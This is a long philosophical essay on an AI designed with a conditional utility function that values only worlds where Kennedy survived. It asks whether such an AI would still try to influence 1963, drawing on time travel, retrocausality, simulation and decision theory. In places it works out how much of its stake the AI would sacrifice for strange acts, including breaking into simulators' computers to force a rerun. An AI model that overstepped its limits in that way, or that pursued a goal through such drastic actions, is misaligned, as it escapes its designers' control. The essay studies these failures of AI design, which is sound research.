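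One objection is that the AI has no experience of altering the past, so for every strange way an act might save Kennedy, there may be another in which it dooms him. If the two are equally likely, they cancel, and the act doesn't change P(N).

Philosophers have long made this sort of objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. There might be other gods with other rules, such as the "perverse master" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) proposes a similar "many muggers" response to a puzzle in which a stranger promises an enormous but very improbable reward.

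The Kennedy AI has a reply that Pascal's gambler lacks, because P(N) is already close to zero and can't go below it. Let s be the chance that an act saves Kennedy if he would otherwise have died, and d the chance that it dooms him if he would otherwise have lived. The act changes P(N) by

(1 − p) × s − p × d

The act can save Kennedy only in worlds where he would otherwise have died, which have probability 1 − p, and can doom him only in worlds where he would have lived, which have probability p. If s and d are equal, the net effect on P(N) is positive whenever p is below one half. With p at 10⁻¹⁵ and s at 10⁻¹², no value of d is large enough to cancel the gain. Even an act that was certain to doom Kennedy in every world where he would have lived would lower P(N) by only 10⁻¹⁵, while raising it by about a thousand times as much.

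A perverse master also cannot punish the AI by doing something terrible in a world where Kennedy died, because all such worlds have utility c. The master would have to save Kennedy and then make that world worse than c. The designer can rule this out by making c the lowest possible utility.

### When the AI has no idea which acts help

The reply compares an attempt with a baseline in which nothing interferes with the past, but the AI has to compare its plans with each other, including the plan to do nothing. If it has no idea which acts help, it has as much reason to think that sitting still would save Kennedy as that building a machine would. Both possibilities raise P(N), so knowing that P(N) cannot fall below zero doesn't help the AI choose between the two plans. The reply's problem is therefore a perverse master who saves Kennedy only if the AI doesn't try to.

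The motive weakens even if doing nothing is less likely than the attempt to change the past. Suppose an attempt has a 10⁻¹² chance of changing the past, and the probability that somebody faked the assassination is 10⁻¹⁵. If doing nothing has no chance of changing the past, the AI would give up as much as 99.9% of its stake to make the attempt. If doing nothing has a tenth of the attempt's chance, the baseline probability rises about a hundredfold and the most the AI would give up falls to 90%. That maximum is 50% if doing nothing has half the attempt's chance, 10% if it has nine tenths, and zero if the chances are equal.

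Whether the AI should treat them as equal is a question about cluelessness, the philosophers' term for being unable to foresee important effects of one's actions. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers a passer-by who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and the effects spread for thousands of years. These effects could easily matter more than the help. But the passer-by has no more reason to think that helping leads to the better future than that walking on does. Greaves argues that the two possibilities should therefore get exactly equal probability, so they cancel out when the passer-by compares helping with walking on.

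On this view, an AI that knows nothing about how to change the past gets no motive from the mere possibility that some act would do it. Greaves makes an exception for effects that are very unlikely whatever one does but whose probability depends in a definite way on the choice, and she counts those in full. If the AI has one physical theory, however improbable, in which building a certain machine sends a signal to 1963 and sitting still does not, it has a reason to build the machine. Cancelling that reason would take an equally probable theory in favour of sitting still, and such a theory may be hard to find.

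Equal probabilities also depend on how the AI divides up the possibilities. Greaves discusses an objection by James Lenman, who rejects the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities with equal evidential support should get equal probability. A well-known problem with the rule is that it can give conflicting answers. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, you could give "red" a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or a much smaller probability by counting each colour separately.

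Greaves thinks the right division is clear enough in a case like that. It is less clear for the Kennedy AI. Suppose the AI could build two machines, each of which might change the past. If the AI divides the possibilities into "trying works" and "doing nothing works", the two are equally likely and it has no motive to try. If it divides them into "the first machine works", "the second machine works" and "doing nothing works", building both machines is twice as likely to succeed as doing nothing, and the AI would give up nearly half its stake to build them.

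Even where the balance seems natural, it may not be perfect. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) objects that requiring exact equality is too strict. For example, helping the old lady makes the passer-by more likely to be her friend five years later. He suggests requiring only that there be no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable consequences to be substantially better. A person can then ignore a slight imbalance because other considerations outweigh it, but the AI has fewer such considerations. If trying is 1% more likely to work than doing nothing, the AI will give up about 1% of its stake to try. If it gives up nothing by trying, any imbalance is enough.

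Friederich also describes a traveller, Alice, who has to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road with no signpost. She knows that only one road leads to the harbour, so the choice matters a great deal, but she has no reason to prefer either. An AI that thinks the past may be open to influence, but doesn't know how to influence it, is in the same position.

An AI that doesn't know which act would change the past may have no motive to try any particular strange act, but a very strong motive to do research. The lecture notes *Value-of-Information* state the general rule that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off, and has no value if it won't change the decision. Suppose that, if the past is open, exactly one of a thousand possible acts would save Kennedy, and that doing nothing is among the thousand. With a 10⁻¹² probability that the past is open, each act adds 10⁻¹⁵ to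 P(N), so none is better than the others. If a study could identify the right act, the AI could raise P(N) from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻¹², and it would give up as much as 99.8% of its stake for that.

The objection from cancelling possibilities, which is strong against blind attempts, is weak when a sceptic extends it to research. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum discussion, considers whether someone who is clueless about the effects of actions can know that learning is better than, for example, resting, when resting might keep open a valuable opportunity that learning would close. Perhaps Kennedy survives only if nobody does the research. To cancel the motive, this would have to be as probable as a study finding something useful. An AI that learns from evidence would find that hard to accept, since it has seen many investigations reveal how things work and presumably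 no case in which not investigating changed the past.

### Influence of exactly zero

An AI that is certain it has no influence over N returns to effective disbelief. The theorem by Armstrong and O'Rourke holds for any constant c, so the four AIs in the table above would all behave alike, even though they wanted different things.

Balanced possibilities also give a net influence of zero, but the next experiment may favour one act over another and bring the motive back. An AI that gives every form of influence a probability of zero can't learn otherwise, for the same reason that Armstrong's denier can't learn about the assassination. The next section discusses whether any rational agent could be that certain.

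Even a very small influence δ may be too large, because δ has to be well below p. If p is 10⁻³⁰, a δ of 10⁻²⁷ rather than zero reverses the AI's priorities, though no test could distinguish the two.

### When N is impossible under every plan

If P(N) is exactly zero whatever the AI does, every plan has an expected utility of c, and the AI is indifferent among all acts. (If only the baseline is zero, and some plan has a little influence, the AI is in the opposite position. No other plan is worth anything to it, so it would accept almost any sacrifice of its stake for that influence.)

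The match between not caring about the assassination worlds and not believing in them also fails here. To find the expected reward of an agent that disbelieves in the assassination, Armstrong and O'Rourke divide by the probability that it didn't happen. When that probability is zero, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, so the disbeliever has no expected reward to maximise. The AI with the conditional utility function can still assign a value to each plan, but every plan gets the same value.

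An indifferent AI may still act. Expected utility gives it no reason to prefer sitting still to starting a war, so its behavior depends on how its program breaks ties, perhaps by taking the first plan on a list or picking one at random. If its utility isn't quite constant across worlds other than N-worlds, the small differences will decide what it does. An AI that cares about ordinary goods even a quadrillionth as much as it once cared about N-worlds will devote itself entirely to those goods once N-worlds are out of the question.

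## How could a past event still be open to influence?

The original comment attributes the influence δ only to "weird physics," without specifying a mechanism. Some of the mechanisms this phrase could refer to are contradictory, and others are consistent but have no evidence behind them. The size of δ and what the AI would have to do in 1963 depend on which mechanism the AI has in mind.

### Changing the past and affecting it

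Lewis (1976) argues in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that nobody can change a past event. A fence changes if it is green on Monday and white on Tuesday, but a momentary event has no later stage that could be different. The same is true of present and future events. People can still affect the future by making it different from what it would have been without them, and Lewis thinks a time traveller could affect the past in the same sense, just by being there.

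Lewis's example is Tim, who travels back to 1920 and the following year lies in wait to shoot his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. Tim has a fine rifle, plenty of practice and a target twenty yards away, so in one sense he can kill his grandfather, but in another sense he can't, because the killing is incompatible with his grandfather's being alive decades later. Lewis finds no contradiction, because what someone "can" do depends on which facts we hold fixed. Tim will fail "for some commonplace reason", such as a sudden noise or a loss of nerve. Bernstein writes in *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future* that philosophers now treat Lewis's views on time travel as the default.

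One of the comment's two possibilities is that the assassination happened and the AI can change it. If Lewis is right, this is a contradiction on a single timeline, so the AI should give it a probability of zero, however strange physics turns out to be. The AI might still affect 1963, but then its agents reached Dallas, Kennedy survived because of them, and nobody ever assassinated him. The films, the autopsy report and the state funeral are part of that same history, so the AI's intervention must have produced the misleading evidence, perhaps by putting a double in the car.

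The comment's two classes of world therefore overlap. In every world where the AI rescues Kennedy, conspirators faked his death, and the AI is one of them. The baseline p covers cases where people would have faked his death without the AI's help, and δ covers cases where they did so because of the AI.

This makes δ more sensitive to evidence than it would be if a rescue could overwrite history. A newly discovered photograph of the shooting counts against a rescue, because the rescuers would have had to forge it. Unlike ordinary conspirators, they could bring a copy of the AI's archive and know exactly what to forge. New evidence should therefore lower δ, but more slowly than it lowers p. Roughly, δ is the chance that the AI can get agents to 1963, multiplied by the chance that they save Kennedy and leave behind exactly the records the AI has seen. If each chance is one in a million, which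 seems generous, δ is 10⁻¹², as in the earlier examples.

In *That Useless Time Machine* (2001), Casati and Varzi imagine a research group whose funders reject its time machine as "practically useless" because travellers can do only what has already been done. *A Useful Time Machine* (2002) replies that travellers do repeat what has been done, but not in a sense that makes the machine useless. The Kennedy AI helps to show why. It doesn't know whether its agents were in Dallas, and if they were, they were there because it later sent them. If it decided to send nobody because the past is settled, it would guarantee that they had never been there.

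A more damaging objection is that time travel is extremely improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) describes Paul Horwich's argument for this, which involves travellers who keep trying to kill their younger selves. Every attempt must fail through some accident, such as a jammed gun or a banana peel. A long run of such accidents with no common cause is about as likely as a fair coin landing heads a thousand times. Nicholas Smith replies that the coincidences are built into the stories and that time travel itself doesn't require them.

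Horwich's argument applies differently to the Kennedy AI, because the AI's attempts don't have to fail. Suppose it sends twenty agents, each with an independent 90% chance of saving Kennedy. The chance that all of them fail is 10⁻²⁰. If the agents reach Dallas, they are much more likely to save him and forge the records than to all fail, even if the forgery has only a one-in-a-million chance of working. The most likely case by far is that the machine never works, which requires no coincidence. The AI disregards that case because all such worlds are worth c unless somebody else faked the assassination.

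### A past with more than one version

Some philosophers try to allow for real change to the past by adding a second time dimension, often called hypertime. At one point in hypertime, 22 November 1963 contains an assassination, and at a later point the same day doesn't. This is no more contradictory than the two colours of the fence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that G. C. Goddu and Peter van Inwagen count this as changing the past, while Smith thinks the traveller merely avoids the original past and visits a different version. *Back to the unchanging past* (2017) agrees with Smith, arguing that no number of extra time dimensions would model a change to the past. In *Changing, Annulling and Otherwising* (2021), Goddu attributes some of the resistance to people confusing changing the past with other things a traveller might do to it.

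For the AI, this dispute is about what its utility function refers to. Its designer wrote "worlds where Kennedy was assassinated", presumably without considering worlds where he was assassinated in one version but not another. If a death in any version counts, a successful rescue still leaves the AI with c, so hypertime gives it no motive. If only the latest version counts, the rescue succeeds, and the AI doesn't need to forge anything because its records come from the earlier version. New photographs of the shooting then aren't evidence against a rescue.

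Parallel branches of history raise the same difficulty. Lewis considers a case in which Tim crosses into another branch and kills his grandfather there. The story is consistent, but the grandfather still lives in the branch Tim came from. Similarly, if an AI rescued Kennedy in another branch, Kennedy would still have been killed in the AI's own branch.

### Closed timelike curves

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has solutions that contain closed timelike curves. A material object following such a curve would always move forward in time by its own clock, yet return to the place and time where it began. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent these curves from forming. The introduction to *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach* (2026) still describes their physical possibility as an open question. Even if they are possible, an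 AI might not be able to reach 1963. A wormhole turned into a time machine today would lead back only as far as today, so the AI would need to find a curve that already passes through the 1960s.

Physicists who study these curves usually require that whatever goes round the loop be consistent with itself. In 1991 David Deutsch proposed a quantum version of this requirement. *Entangling Disciplines* (2025) explains that a classical system can meet the requirement only in very specific states, so a time traveller who intends murder either can't make the trip or can't succeed. A quantum system, however, can meet it for any interaction between past and future selves.

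Suppose, for example, that the AI sends a rescuer exactly when Kennedy has died, the rescuer always succeeds, and without a rescuer Kennedy always dies. No definite outcome is consistent, because if he dies, he is rescued, and if he lives, nobody comes and he dies. A probability can be consistent, however. Let q be the probability of his death in the state that enters the loop. After one trip round, the probability is 1 − q, and consistency requires the two to be equal, so q is one half. Deutsch applies his condition to the density matrix, a quantum description that can represent such mixtures of outcomes, and he showed that a consistent density matrix always exists for finite systems.

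A probability of one half would be very high for an AI used to working with 10⁻¹². But *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach* notes that a consistent mixture doesn't specify what actually happens to a particle in the loop, and it wouldn't specify what happened to Kennedy either. If the two halves of the mixture are parallel histories, the AI's records suggest that it is in the one where he died.

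The AI's agents might also forget their purpose. Carlo Rovelli's *Can we travel to the past?* (2019) explains that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, can't rise all the way round a closed loop, because it has to return to its initial value. Memory and decision-making depend on rising entropy, so a traveller can't accumulate memories for the entire trip.

Gavassino (2024), in *Life on a closed timelike curve*, proves a quantum version of this for a sealed spaceship in a rotating universe. Along the ship's path, moving forward in time amounts to rotating about the universe's axis, and a full rotation returns any quantum system to its original state. If H is the operator for the ship's energy and T is the duration of the loop by the ship's clock, then in natural units

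e^(−iHT) = 1

The equation forces differences between the ship's energy levels to be multiples of 2π/T. For a loop lasting a year, this spacing is only about 10⁻²² electronvolts, but it makes everything on board return to its initial state. An unstable particle that decays early in the trip re-forms near the end. The same process erases any memory formed on the way. At the point of lowest entropy, order appears without any ordinary cause. There might be a book that nobody wrote, or an old man who remembers being the passenger when he was younger, though his memories are probably false.

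An archive of assassination records compiled on such a ship would therefore be blank by the end of the loop, and the agents would lose their main advantage over other conspirators. But the proof assumes that the ship stays thermally isolated for the entire loop and that the curve follows a symmetry of spacetime, so it doesn't cover an agent who boards in one decade and gets off in another. Gavassino takes no position on whether closed timelike curves exist.

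### Influence through quantum measurement

Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, called retrocausal, include influences that run backward in time without any traveller. They are responses to Bell's theorem, which concerns pairs of particles that give correlated results when measured far apart. The theorem shows that no theory can reproduce these correlations if it forbids influences faster than light and assumes that the particles' earlier properties are independent of which measurements experimenters later choose. Retrocausal theories drop the assumption of independence. In the physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard's version, the influence zigzags from one detector back in time to the particles' common source, then forward to the other detector.

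The review *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) describes retrocausality as an active field of research, but a controversial and experimentally unverified one. Researchers don't agree on what the term means. Sabine Hossenfelder thinks the idea of a cause travelling back in time is meaningless, and that these theories are versions of superdeterminism, in which the shared past fixes both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) argues that retrocausality and superdeterminism are distinct if we interpret retrocausal models by causal order rather than temporal order.

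*Retrieving the Baby* (2026) argues that the correlations may be artefacts of selection, which would require no causal link between the two measurements. For example, if a college admits only students who are good at either sport or mathematics, the two talents will appear negatively related among its students, even if they are unrelated in the population. According to *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026), the proposal is limited because it assumes a wider set of quantum correlations from which the selection is made. If the proposal is correct, the correlations are much weaker evidence for influence on the past.

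None of these theories would help the AI much even if they were true. They describe unreadable influences on particles, but a rescue would require a usable influence on something like a bullet or a motorcade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019) finds no good evidence that anybody can send a signal to the past. This is also an objection to the theories, because they have to explain why influences that reach the past always balance out so that nobody can use them.

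The same entry discusses an old objection to backward causation, the bilking argument. If a later act is supposed to cause an earlier event, an experimenter could wait until the event had occurred and then refuse to perform the act. The philosopher Michael Dummett replied that the objection works only if the experimenter can find out, independently of any intention to bring the event about, whether it occurred. In quantum experiments, checking whether the event occurred may disturb it.

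The Kennedy AI seems to be in the worst position to use Dummett's reply, since it has a whole archive of evidence that Kennedy was killed. But in any world where its agents saved him, the archive is wrong. On a single timeline, the AI can affect only what its evidence doesn't rule out, and that evidence leaves only a very small chance that Kennedy was saved.

### Records and the direction of influence

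The philosopher David Albert argues that we can influence "much about the future and next to nothing about the past" because the present contains records of the past and none of the future. His explanation doesn't rely on a ban on time travel. *Backward Causation* (Stradis, 2022) reconstructs his account as a test, in which one event causes another if both happen and the second wouldn't have happened without the first. To apply the test, we alter the present state of the world just enough to remove the first event. We then use the laws of physics, and the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy, to work out what probably happened at other times.

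Suppose the AI raises a robot arm. If we remove that movement from the present, the films, the bullet fragments and the witnesses' memories remain, so the calculation gives a shooting in Dallas whether or not the arm moves. Few events of the twentieth century left more records, so the assassination is a poor example of a past event that might be open to influence.

A well-known objection is that events without records seem to lack this protection. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no trace, and somebody keeps their fingers still. Had they clicked their fingers, the present would still contain no trace of Atlantis, and the calculation would give a low probability that the city had existed. By Albert's test, keeping their fingers still therefore causes Atlantis to have existed. Albert accepts this, but points out that nobody could ever detect such an influence.

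Stradis objects that the past would then be full of such cases, because countless small events leave no obvious trace. For example, keeping one's fingers still today would cause a carp to have splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty. He answers that records spread out instead of disappearing. The splash makes a wave, the wave startles a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. The well-fed frog is very weak evidence of a splash, but the number of such traces keeps growing, and together they fix what happened. This answer depends on events usually leaving several records, an assumption Stradis calls plausible but doesn't prove.

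On Albert's account, an act can count as a cause of a past event without making that event more probable. If Kennedy secretly survived and his survival left no trace, then it is like Atlantis, and the AI's slightest movement would count as one of its causes. But the calculation makes his survival equally improbable whether the arm goes up or stays down. P(N) is therefore the same under both plans, δ is zero, and this possibility gives the AI no motive to act.

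Stradis also discusses an example in which the probability does change. Mathias Frisch imagines a pianist who can't remember whether they have played a melody once or twice, but who always plays the piece correctly. If they now choose the ending that follows the first playing, they have probably played the melody only once. On Albert's test, the choice seems to control the past, provided that the choice is the only record of how many times the melody was played. Stradis replies that it almost never is, because the earlier playing also leaves traces in the pianist's brain and in the air of the room.

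Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, says such puzzles arise from using one kind of "what if" for two purposes. Sometimes we ask what else would probably be true if something had happened, and sometimes we ask what we could bring about by doing it. She argues that no single analysis should be expected to answer both questions. The pianist's choice is good evidence about the past, but it may not give the pianist any control over the past. Whether an AI would act on such evidence depends on its decision theory.

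### A world that somebody could rerun

The AI might also be living in a simulation. If the simulation's makers saved its state on the morning of 22 November 1963, they could restart it from that point with a faulty rifle. The AI would only need to persuade them to do so, or break into their computers and do it itself. This wouldn't require backward causation, because the rerun would come after the AI's action in the makers' time.

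A rerun has the same ambiguity as hypertime, since the original run still happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count a visit to a perfect virtual recreation of a past era as time travel, and suggests that visiting another version of the past may be more like this than like real time travel. Whether a rerun counts would again depend on the AI's definition of N.

The possibility of a simulation also raises the baseline p. The makers might have started the simulation in 1990, with false records of everything earlier. In that case no assassination took place in the AI's world, and N is true whatever the AI does. Let s be the probability that the world is a simulation. Given a simulation, let f be the probability that it began after 1963, and r the amount by which the AI's efforts raise the chance of a suitable rerun. If simulations are the main source of both p and δ, then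 p is about s × f and δ is about s × r, so δ/p is about r/f.

The probability s cancels out, so an AI that is almost certain it is in a simulation would have the same motive to get the past rerun as one that puts the probability at one in a billion. If f is one in a hundred and r is one in 100,000, δ is a thousandth of p, and the AI would give up about 0.1% of its stake. The motive would be strong only if the makers were more likely to rerun 1963 because of the AI than to have left 1963 out.

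### Can the influence be exactly zero?

If an AI could rationally give all these strange mechanisms a probability of zero, it would be certain it has no influence and would go back to effective disbelief. Many philosophers think it couldn't, because they accept a principle called regularity, which requires a rational agent to give every possible proposition a probability above zero.

One reason not to assign a probability of zero is that an agent that assigns zero to something true, as Armstrong's denier does, can never learn that it is true. Another is that an agent that assigns zero to a possible event has no reason to refuse a bet in which it loses everything if the event happens and wins nothing if it doesn't, because it calculates the bet's expected value as zero.

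The philosopher Alan Hájek doubts that rationality requires regularity, which means giving every possibility a probability above zero. In a standard objection, an infinitely sharp dart lands at random on a line and could hit any point. At most a thousand points can each have a probability of at least one in a thousand, at most a million can each have a probability of at least one in a million, and so on. A line has so many points that most must have a probability of exactly zero. Defenders of regularity can use infinitesimals, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Hájek answers that for any such system of numbers, some set of possibilities will be too large for it.

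The dart example shows that some possible propositions may have a probability of zero, but it gives no particular reason to assign zero to influence on 1963. The claim that some plan could affect 1963 is broader than the claim that a dart hits one exact point among infinitely many, because it would be true under many different physical theories, including some that physicists study. A physicist who gave it a probability of exactly zero would be claiming certainty about an open question.

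Regularity doesn't give the AI much of a motive either. It rules out only a probability of zero, so an infinitesimal δ would satisfy it, and the AI would not give up any ordinary fraction of its stake for an infinitesimal δ. Regularity also doesn't apply to contradictions, so changing the past on a single timeline can still have a probability of zero. Even influences that are possible can cancel each other out, leaving δ at zero.

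### The chance of an error in the theory

An argument about scientific error says more about the size of δ. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

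P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report's figure were zero, the probability would still be one in a million. The possibility of error therefore limits how small a probability we can reasonably assign.

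A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors also never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model doesn't fit the case, or its calculations contain a mistake. Gavassino's proof, for example, could be mathematically correct and still be irrelevant if the AI's agents don't travel in a sealed ship.

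Now let X be the claim that the AI has a usable influence over 1963. Suppose current physics rules this out, but there is a one in a thousand chance that physics is wrong in some relevant way. If one in a billion of those errors would give the AI such an influence, δ is 10⁻¹². The AI can therefore be very confident in physics and still have the same δ as in the earlier examples.

The one-in-a-billion figure is the weak point of this estimate. Most errors in physics would not make it possible to influence what happened in Dallas, and nobody knows what fraction would. If the fraction is one in 10³⁰, the floor on the probability is much lower, though still above zero. Further arguments against influence also lower the floor, provided that they are independent. Three independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, have a one-in-a-billion chance of all being wrong.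 But the arguments from entropy, from the lack of signals to the past and from Hawking's conjecture all rely on current physics, so one deep mistake there might defeat all three.

The same reasoning also raises p, which weakens the AI's motive to influence the past. The AI's case that nobody faked the assassination could also be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is again one in a thousand, and Kennedy survived in one in ten thousand of the cases with a flaw, p is at least 10⁻⁷. This is a hundred million times larger than the 10⁻¹⁵ of the earlier examples, which now looks much too small for an AI that takes its own fallibility seriously. With δ at 10⁻¹², the AI would give up only about 0.001% of its stake to influence the past. For δ to exceed p, the AI would have to be more likely to be wrong about physics in a way that lets it influence 1963 than to be wrong about whether Kennedy survived.

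## Does the influence have to be causal?

The AI's expected utility is c + P(N given a) × G(a), and decision theorists interpret "P(N given a)" in more than one way. It can mean how probable the plan would make N, or how probable N looks to someone who learns that the AI has adopted the plan. The two probabilities are the same for most decisions, but they can differ when the event is in the past. An AI that uses the second interpretation might try to save Kennedy even if it has no way to causally affect what happened in 1963.

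### Counting only what an act causes

Causal decision theory uses the first reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, it lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on the agent's options, but only where the dependence is causal. Lewis's version, which *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* examines, relies on dependency hypotheses. Each of these specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, then

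P(N given a) = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × (chance of N under K if the AI does a)

The weights P(K) are the same for every plan, because nothing the AI does affects which hypothesis is true. In the Kennedy case, three hypotheses are enough. Suppose the ordinary plan has a stake of 60 and the influence plan uses up half of it.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Ordinary plan | Influence plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
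| The past is fixed and Kennedy was assassinated | almost 1 | c | c |
| The past is fixed and nobody assassinated him | 10⁻¹⁵ | c + 60 | c + 30 |
| Nobody assassinated him if, and only if, the AI follows the influence plan | 10⁻¹² | c | c + 30 |

The first row has nearly all the probability but gives the AI no reason to prefer either plan. The ordinary plan is better by 30 in the second row, and the influence plan is better by 30 in the third, but the third row is a thousand times as probable as the second. So a causal AI that is almost certain it can't influence the past will still choose the influence plan, because of the remaining trillionth of probability.

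The probabilities in the second and third rows are the p and δ of the earlier calculations. If the probability in the third row is zero, the AI prefers the ordinary plan. A causal AI will therefore choose differently only if it gives some credence to backward causation, or to a substitute such as a rerun of a simulated 1963.

### Counting acts as evidence

Evidential decision theory doesn't require the influence to be causal. It recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, so P(N given a) becomes an ordinary conditional probability, P(N | a). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contrasts this with a formal version of causal decision theory, which draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links between the act and its causes, and then sets the act directly. With those links cut, the act is no longer evidence about what led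 to it.

Suppose that if conspirators hid Kennedy in 1963, they later founded an AI company. Half of the AIs they build choose to broadcast his campaign song, compared with one in a thousand other AIs. With p at 10⁻¹⁵, N has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ if the AI broadcasts the song and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ if it doesn't. An evidential AI would give up as much as 99.9% of its stake to broadcast the song. A causal AI would see no point, because playing a song now can't affect whether the conspirators hid Kennedy.

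Looking for good news does not work in the same way. Suppose the AI can open a sealed file. If N is true, there is an even chance that the file contains a genuine confession, and if N is false, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it contains a hoax. Finding a confession would raise P(N) from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the chance of finding one is only about one in a billion. Finding nothing, which is almost certain, would halve P(N). Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average exactly 10⁻¹⁵. This holds for any search, because

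P(N) = P(E) × P(N | E) + P(not E) × P(N | not E)

where E is any evidence the search might turn up. The file may still be worth opening if it would help the AI choose a better plan, but the AI can't expect it to make N more probable. Nor can it gain by forging a confession and then erasing its memory of doing so, since the AI judges the plan by what it knows now. The song is different because the choice to broadcast it is itself the evidence.

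Even so, an AI that understands itself well enough may lose its reason to broadcast the song. If it inspects its own code and finds a built-in fondness for the song, it already knows whatever it would have learned about its makers from the broadcast. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imagined tickle that reveals an urge before anyone acts on it. The defence fails if the AI can't detect what is driving its choice.

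Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where self-knowledge does not help. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether the scandal has happened. The researcher asks the AI for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The AI knows this rule. An evidential AI that receives the demand pays, because paying means there is no scandal. But the payment does not prevent a scandal, and an AI that pays will receive the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

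If the researcher's rule concerned Kennedy's survival instead, a perfect predictor would earn almost nothing, because an AI that pays would receive the demand only if he had survived. A worse predictor would make more money. If 1% of the researcher's predictions are wrong, an AI that pays will receive the demand in about 1% of the worlds where Kennedy died. Once it receives the demand, N is about 9,800 times as probable if it pays as if it refuses, so it would hand over as much as 99.99% of its stake, while a causal AI would refuse.

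### A prayer and a dance

People sometimes try to affect the past. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, imagines a father who hears on the radio that a ship sank in the Atlantic two hours ago, with few survivors. His son was on board, and he immediately prays that his son was not among the drowned. Dummett understands that orthodox Jewish theologians consider such a prayer blasphemous, because it asks God to do something logically impossible. He disagrees, because the father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to change the fate of a son who has drowned. God, who knows the future, would have known then that the prayer was coming.

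The son may have survived because of the prayer, so it is wrong to object that the prayer is useless if he drowned and unnecessary if he survived. Dummett compares this objection to an argument that was popular in London during the bombing. People argued that a shelter won't save you if a bomb is going to kill you, and that you don't need one if no bomb is going to kill you. This argument fails because the shelter may be the reason you survive.

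The father's case relies on God's foreknowledge, so Dummett adds one that doesn't. Every second year, a tribe sends its young men to prove their courage by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two and spend two coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after four. When visitors tell him that the last two days are pointless, he answers that experience shows otherwise. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results, and both times he himself fell ill after the fourth day, the hunters turned out to have been cowards.

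The visitors then challenge him to dance after observers return and report cowardice. Sometimes he dances and the report stands, which weakens his belief a little. Sometimes an accident such as a snakebite stops him. Sometimes he dances and later discovers that somebody had bribed the observers to lie. If the first two results are rare enough, he can keep believing both that his dancing is correlated with earlier bravery and that he is free to dance when he likes. But he has to give up a third belief, that he can find out what happened on the hunt independently of whether he intends to dance. Most people would sooner give up one of the other two, but Dummett knows of no argument that would compel the chief to do so.

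Before this challenge, the chief used to stop dancing as soon as the observers reported. He knew that they might be wrong, but thought it too unlikely for a dance to make a significant difference. An AI with a conditional utility function that valued only the worlds with brave hunters would carry on. Suppose that, before any report, dancing raises the probability that the hunters were brave from 1/2 to 3/4. The AI would then give up as much as a third of its stake to dance. Now suppose that observers who are wrong one time in a million report cowardice. The probability of bravery falls to about one in a million without the dance and three in a million with it. The chief can reasonably ignore a gain of two in a million, but the AI would now give up as much as two thirds of its stake to dance.

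Some critics read Dummett as defending only agents who don't know whether the past event happened. That reading would exclude an AI with a full archive on the assassination. Hasan (2014), in *Defending Backwards*, calls it a misreading. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues against Dummett that there is no need to limit what the agent knows. In his closing pages, Dummett allows for a man who has grounds to think an event didn't happen but still believes his intention to act makes it more probable than it would otherwise be. Dummett finds this attitude paradoxical and unnatural, but not demonstrably irrational.

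The Kennedy AI has roughly this attitude, but with much less support. The chief can point to a record of many hunts, but there was only one motorcade in Dallas, and no series of trials connects anything the AI might do with how the motorcade ended.

### Bets on the distant past

The chief reasons from a correlation, and a causal theorist would ask whether his dancing causes the bravery. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that this concern with causes can lead to a guaranteed loss. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2. She believes that the past determines her choice and that she is free to make it.

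| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

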